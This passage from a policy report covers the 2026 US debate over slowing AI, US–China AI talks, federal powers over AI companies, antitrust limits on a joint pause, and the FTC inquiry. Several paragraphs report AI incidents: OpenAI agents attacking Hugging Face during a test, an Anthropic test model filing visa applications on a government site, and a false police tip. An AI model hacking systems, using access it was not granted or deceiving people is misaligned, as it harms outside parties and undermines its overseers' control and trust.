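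Other Chinese experts stressed commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites several experts who think both American camps want to contain China. State media choose whom to quote, so these comments are poor evidence of what Chinese scientists generally believe. But the experts are right that Trump and Amodei both want America to stay ahead.

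Chinese leaders have also issued warnings about AI. The security minister warned mostly about what American AI could do to China, a threat that could as easily persuade Beijing to build faster as to slow down. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that a slowdown depends on making China "properly scared" of AI itself.

Xi's position is less clear. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", but that an agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries had not even settled which models to test or how. George Chen of The Asia Group, another consultancy, said that Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power and would not ask America's permission to speed up or slow down. Xi may want both safety talks and the freedom to set China's pace, just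 as Speaker Johnson wants safety measures but no moratorium.

No public statement shows Xi offering to slow down, so the third step of Trump's argument is correct for now. But Trump had also rejected a slowdown, and neither leader can find out whether the other would agree to one while refusing it himself. Any agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a guide to possible inspection methods, gives an example of a working deal that begins only after a "warning shot", an AI incident alarming enough to change minds. European governments were another obstacle, saying that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

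### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI safety while Trump dismissed the danger. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At preparatory meetings the weekend before the visit, Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI emergencies. According to China's account, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump during the visit that their countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

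The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September. According to the summary in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two countries would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, meeting next by November, and would open a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both points. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence.

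The promises are modest. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each government would tell the other. Neither promise limits what a company may build. A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although the White House had just announced talks on the subject.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China's account repeated that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and reports that Trump said they had discussed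 superintelligence without going into what it meant.

Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. A person could be "involved" by choosing each target, or only by switching on a system that then chooses targets itself.

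If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump and Xi agreed on something close to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, one of the two limits the Pentagon had punished the company for defending. The Pentagon could reply that it had objected to a supplier setting the rule, which an elected president is entitled to do. But the agreement weakens any claim that the limit itself was unreasonable.

Trump's language had changed since September. On 14 September he wrote that America needed no guardrail except a smart president, but two months later he told reporters that it needed some guardrails in common with China. This was closer to his remark in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", and is hard to reconcile with his calling the danger a hoax. His view of a slowdown had not changed. None of the reported agreements would slow AI development in either country, and just before the Shenzhen meeting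 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, as Amodei had asked in September.

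## Whether the government's existing powers are enough

Trump's claim that the government already has tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies is easier to check than his claims about extinction or China. He added on 19 September that the existing criminal and civil justice system could handle bad behaviour in the industry, and that he would form an "AI Force" to do so (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). By then his administration had used some of these powers against Anthropic.

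### What the government can already do

| Power | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep foreigners away from a model at short notice, which in June took two models away from everyone | Set a standard of safety that a company could meet in advance |
| Procurement bans | Cost a company its federal customers | Put much pressure on a company that sells little to the government |
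| Criminal law on hacking | Punish people who use AI to break into computers | Easily reach a company whose AI breaks in when nobody meant it to |
| Consumer protection law | Force companies to hand over documents, and stop unfair or deceptive practices | Require approval of a model before release |
| The executive order of June 2026 | Give officials an early look at models that are good at hacking | Make any company take part |

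Trump is right that some of these powers are strong. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House proved it had a "kill switch" when it blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June. She adds that the White House had to use export control law because the United States has no law specifically about AI safety. Export rules govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to restricting a model that an official thinks is unsafe in anyone's hands.

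Criminal law is weakest in the kind of case that caused alarm in 2026. The main federal hacking statute applies to someone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. It covers a thief who sends an AI agent into a bank's systems. But a prosecutor would have to find a person who meant the attack to happen, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff did let the test continue after a security alert, but that looks more like carelessness, which is usually a matter for civil lawsuits.

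The government can also get its way informally. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Around the same time, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a Commerce Department testing centre early access to their models. A company that sells to the government or fears an export ban has good reason to comply.

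### The executive order of June 2026

Trump came to the order reluctantly. On the first day of his second term he revoked Joe Biden's order telling AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Officials alarmed by Mythos later revived the idea in a voluntary form, and Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had led a last-minute push against the draft, and Trump postponed the signing ceremony. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed an order on 2 June, less than two weeks later. Musk endorsed a slowdown less than four months after he fought voluntary vetting.

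The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is only three pages long. Much of it concerns the defence of government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3 deals with new models and works like this:

1. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
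2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The second and third steps depend on the developer's consent. Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for a new model. In section 4 he told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud.

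The order would probably have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary system, and the attack came in mid-July. Even if the system had been in place, it would not have covered the more capable of OpenAI's two models, because the 30 days count back from a planned release and OpenAI did not intend to release that model. The test also measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving people or designing its own successor would not qualify.

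### What a new law would add

Prosecutors, regulators and people who sue companies mostly act after something has gone wrong. For most products that is enough, because the company can pay for the damage and fix the fault. Amodei fears damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or an irreversible loss of control, and a penalty afterwards is little use against either. His November proposals would therefore give companies duties before any harm occurs.

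He also wants outside testing to be compulsory. Labs can currently refuse it, and a lab with something to hide is both the most likely to refuse and the most in need of testing.

Rules set by executive order may not last. Trump cancelled Biden's testing requirements in a day, and the next president could cancel Trump's order just as quickly. Congress can also repeal laws, but it rarely acts that quickly.

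A president could impose some advance duties without Congress. Biden based part of his order on the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that Hegseth threatened to use on Anthropic, although lawyers disagreed about how much the law allowed. So Trump may well have more power over AI companies than he has used, which supports his claim about the government's powers but does not make his policy sufficient.

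Some duties of this kind already exist in state law. The Decoder reports that California's act introduced disclosure rules and whistleblower protections from 2026. On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, sponsors of AI laws in California, New York and Illinois urged the companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). The administration has been trying to stop such laws from spreading. Platformer cites a report that Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop theirs. These efforts make it hard for the administration to argue that existing law is enough.

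#### The case against new rules

Opponents say a new law would entrench the leading companies. A column in the Washington Examiner argues that industries tend to oppose regulation until they grow large and realise it can keep competitors out. It accuses Anthropic of trying to block smaller rivals by endorsing new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. Sacks has made the same charge since 2025, when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple national standards could protect smaller firms.

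Both sides are partly right. Amodei's proposals apply to frontier labs, so they would hardly affect a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model. The burden would fall hardest on a company trying to become a frontier lab, which would have to pay for evaluators and lawyers before it had much revenue. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation supports both sides, because it thrives under such regulation but two companies make nearly all the world's large airliners.

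Rules would also slow the industry down, which is part of what supporters of a slowdown want. For everyone else the delay is a drawback, and how serious it is depends on details such as how long a company would have to wait before using a new model in its own research.

A different objection is that a government could abuse a licensing power. According to Platformer, critics fear that the Trump administration would refuse to license models it considered "woke", or would demand favours in return for approval. The Pentagon dispute makes this fear reasonable. But the government blocked two of Anthropic's models in June without a licensing law, so the lack of one does not protect companies much. A law with set criteria and a right of appeal might protect them better.

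### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption because of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Judges usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a joint pause would look like an agreement to limit output, since rival labs would be promising one another to hold back new models.

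The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a slowdown. A lab that pauses by itself has made no agreement and runs little risk. Labs could also each sign a contract with the same outside auditor, who would test their models and trigger pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. A formal pact between the labs is the riskiest option. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, would also be the best evidence in court that the labs had an agreement.

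Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges might be more sympathetic about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the labs. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages even if they expect to win. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust suits may also deter joint safety testing and information sharing.

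A friendly administration could reduce the risk but not remove it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidance, and they have opened a public inquiry into the rules for collaboration between competitors. But state attorneys general and customers could still sue. Four consumers sued six days after Amodei's essay, claiming that a slowdown would reduce the value of the AI subscriptions they had paid for. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, Ma reports. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI "could kill us all", but he objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between companies.

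The remaining option is for Congress to pass a new law. An article in Lawfare suggests a safe harbour for safety work, modelled on the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Felstead preferred a law requiring labs to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger, though he thought it unlikely in the near term. Labs that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, so they would not need an exemption to do so. Amodei's November proposal that the government should be able to block dangerous training is close to Felstead's.

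#### David Sacks's answer

Sacks responded to the request on 13 September. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, and that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them "to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected what he saw as two of their demands, that the government suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and that it create an approval process to supersede product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, the group Amodei had named as an evaluator.

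Each lab is allowed to slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. But Sacks was careless in telling the labs to "agree", because an agreement could get them sued. He also didn't address why they want one, which is that a lab that stops alone mostly changes which lab is ahead.

Altman seems to have been less worried about the law than Amodei. He wrote that weekend that the labs would need the government's help "for international coordination" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Soon afterwards he said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

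Sacks relies on product liability, which makes the company that knows most about a risk pay for the damage, without officials having to guess in advance which models are dangerous. Constantin notes that Europe has moved the same way and from 9 December will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Liability also works only for damage that a company could afford to pay for, which excludes the disasters Amodei has in mind. Amodei's November proposals would keep companies liable even when they had followed the rules, so his version of an approval process would not replace liability in the way Sacks feared.

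Some critics of the administration also oppose the exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington has "real leadership".

### The reporting rule of October

In early October Trump turned his AI Force into the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

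On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department had processed none of them. An Anthropic model had also given the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The task force responded on 9 October by announcing that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

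*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force insisted that reporting was "not optional", but it cited no statute and named no penalty. Instead, it referred to the accord the companies signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". The task force also did not define "immediately". Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and without a legal deadline it is hard to say whether 8 October was too late to report them. Companies will probably comply anyway, because the government has other ways to hurt them.

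*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, presumably the council that Sacks co-chairs, on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic is close to the danger that Trump had called a hoax a month earlier.

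### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies, whom the agency did not identify, received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

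The marketing materials matter because the FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises its AI as safe when it knows otherwise may be deceiving its customers. An AI that breaks into a stranger's computers during an internal test is a harder case, because the company need not have misled any customer. The agency could argue that the test was unfair to the people it harmed, but that would stretch a law meant mainly to protect consumers.

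No public evidence links the inquiry to Trump's attacks in September. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the inquiry began in the summer, so it probably predates Trump's posts. The summer's hacks were reason enough to open an inquiry. The FTC also sent demands of similar length to OpenAI, whose chief executive was on better terms with Trump.

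The grounds for suspicion are circumstantial. The demand for testimony arrived the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, and Ferguson co-leads the task force with Michael, one of the company's fiercest opponents in government. Curi writes that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm a warning in the company's prospectus that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. Stronger evidence would be a message connecting the inquiry to the quarrel, or proof that the FTC had treated OpenAI more leniently over similar incidents.

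### Congress, the parties and the voters

Stan reports that Vice President JD Vance and Speaker Johnson backed Trump after the posts of 14 September, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Vance had already suggested, in Paris in February 2025, that firms asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors.

The rest of the administration was less united. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Atlantic*, describes Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent as open to regulation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, opposed federal intervention, although his department had issued the June directive. Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026) reports that aides had also urged Trump to announce new rules in a prime-time address. Raw Story is hostile to Trump and was relaying other outlets' reports,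 but its account fits the safety accord, task force and reporting rule that the White House had within a month.

In March, Sacks said that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like*, 2026). By mid-September, Congress had passed nothing comprehensive. The AI Kill Switch Act was pending, and Bernie Sanders was still promising his bill for a pause. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced models a year earlier. Garekar found that congressional leaders thought something should be done but had no firm plans.

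Their voters were not the obstacle. *Fortune* reported in May that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulating AI, and in the *Politico* poll from the autumn most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Neither finding shows much about which rules people would accept, or what they would give up for them. Someone who wants to stop a data centre near her home, for example, may have no opinion on whether evaluators should have desks at OpenAI.

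On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Once they take control in January 2027, they will decide which AI bills come to a vote, and their committees can summon officials and AI executives to testify.

A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a bill he cannot easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Or they could offer him the limit on state AI laws he has wanted since 2025, but that would mean giving up some of the few binding rules already in force.
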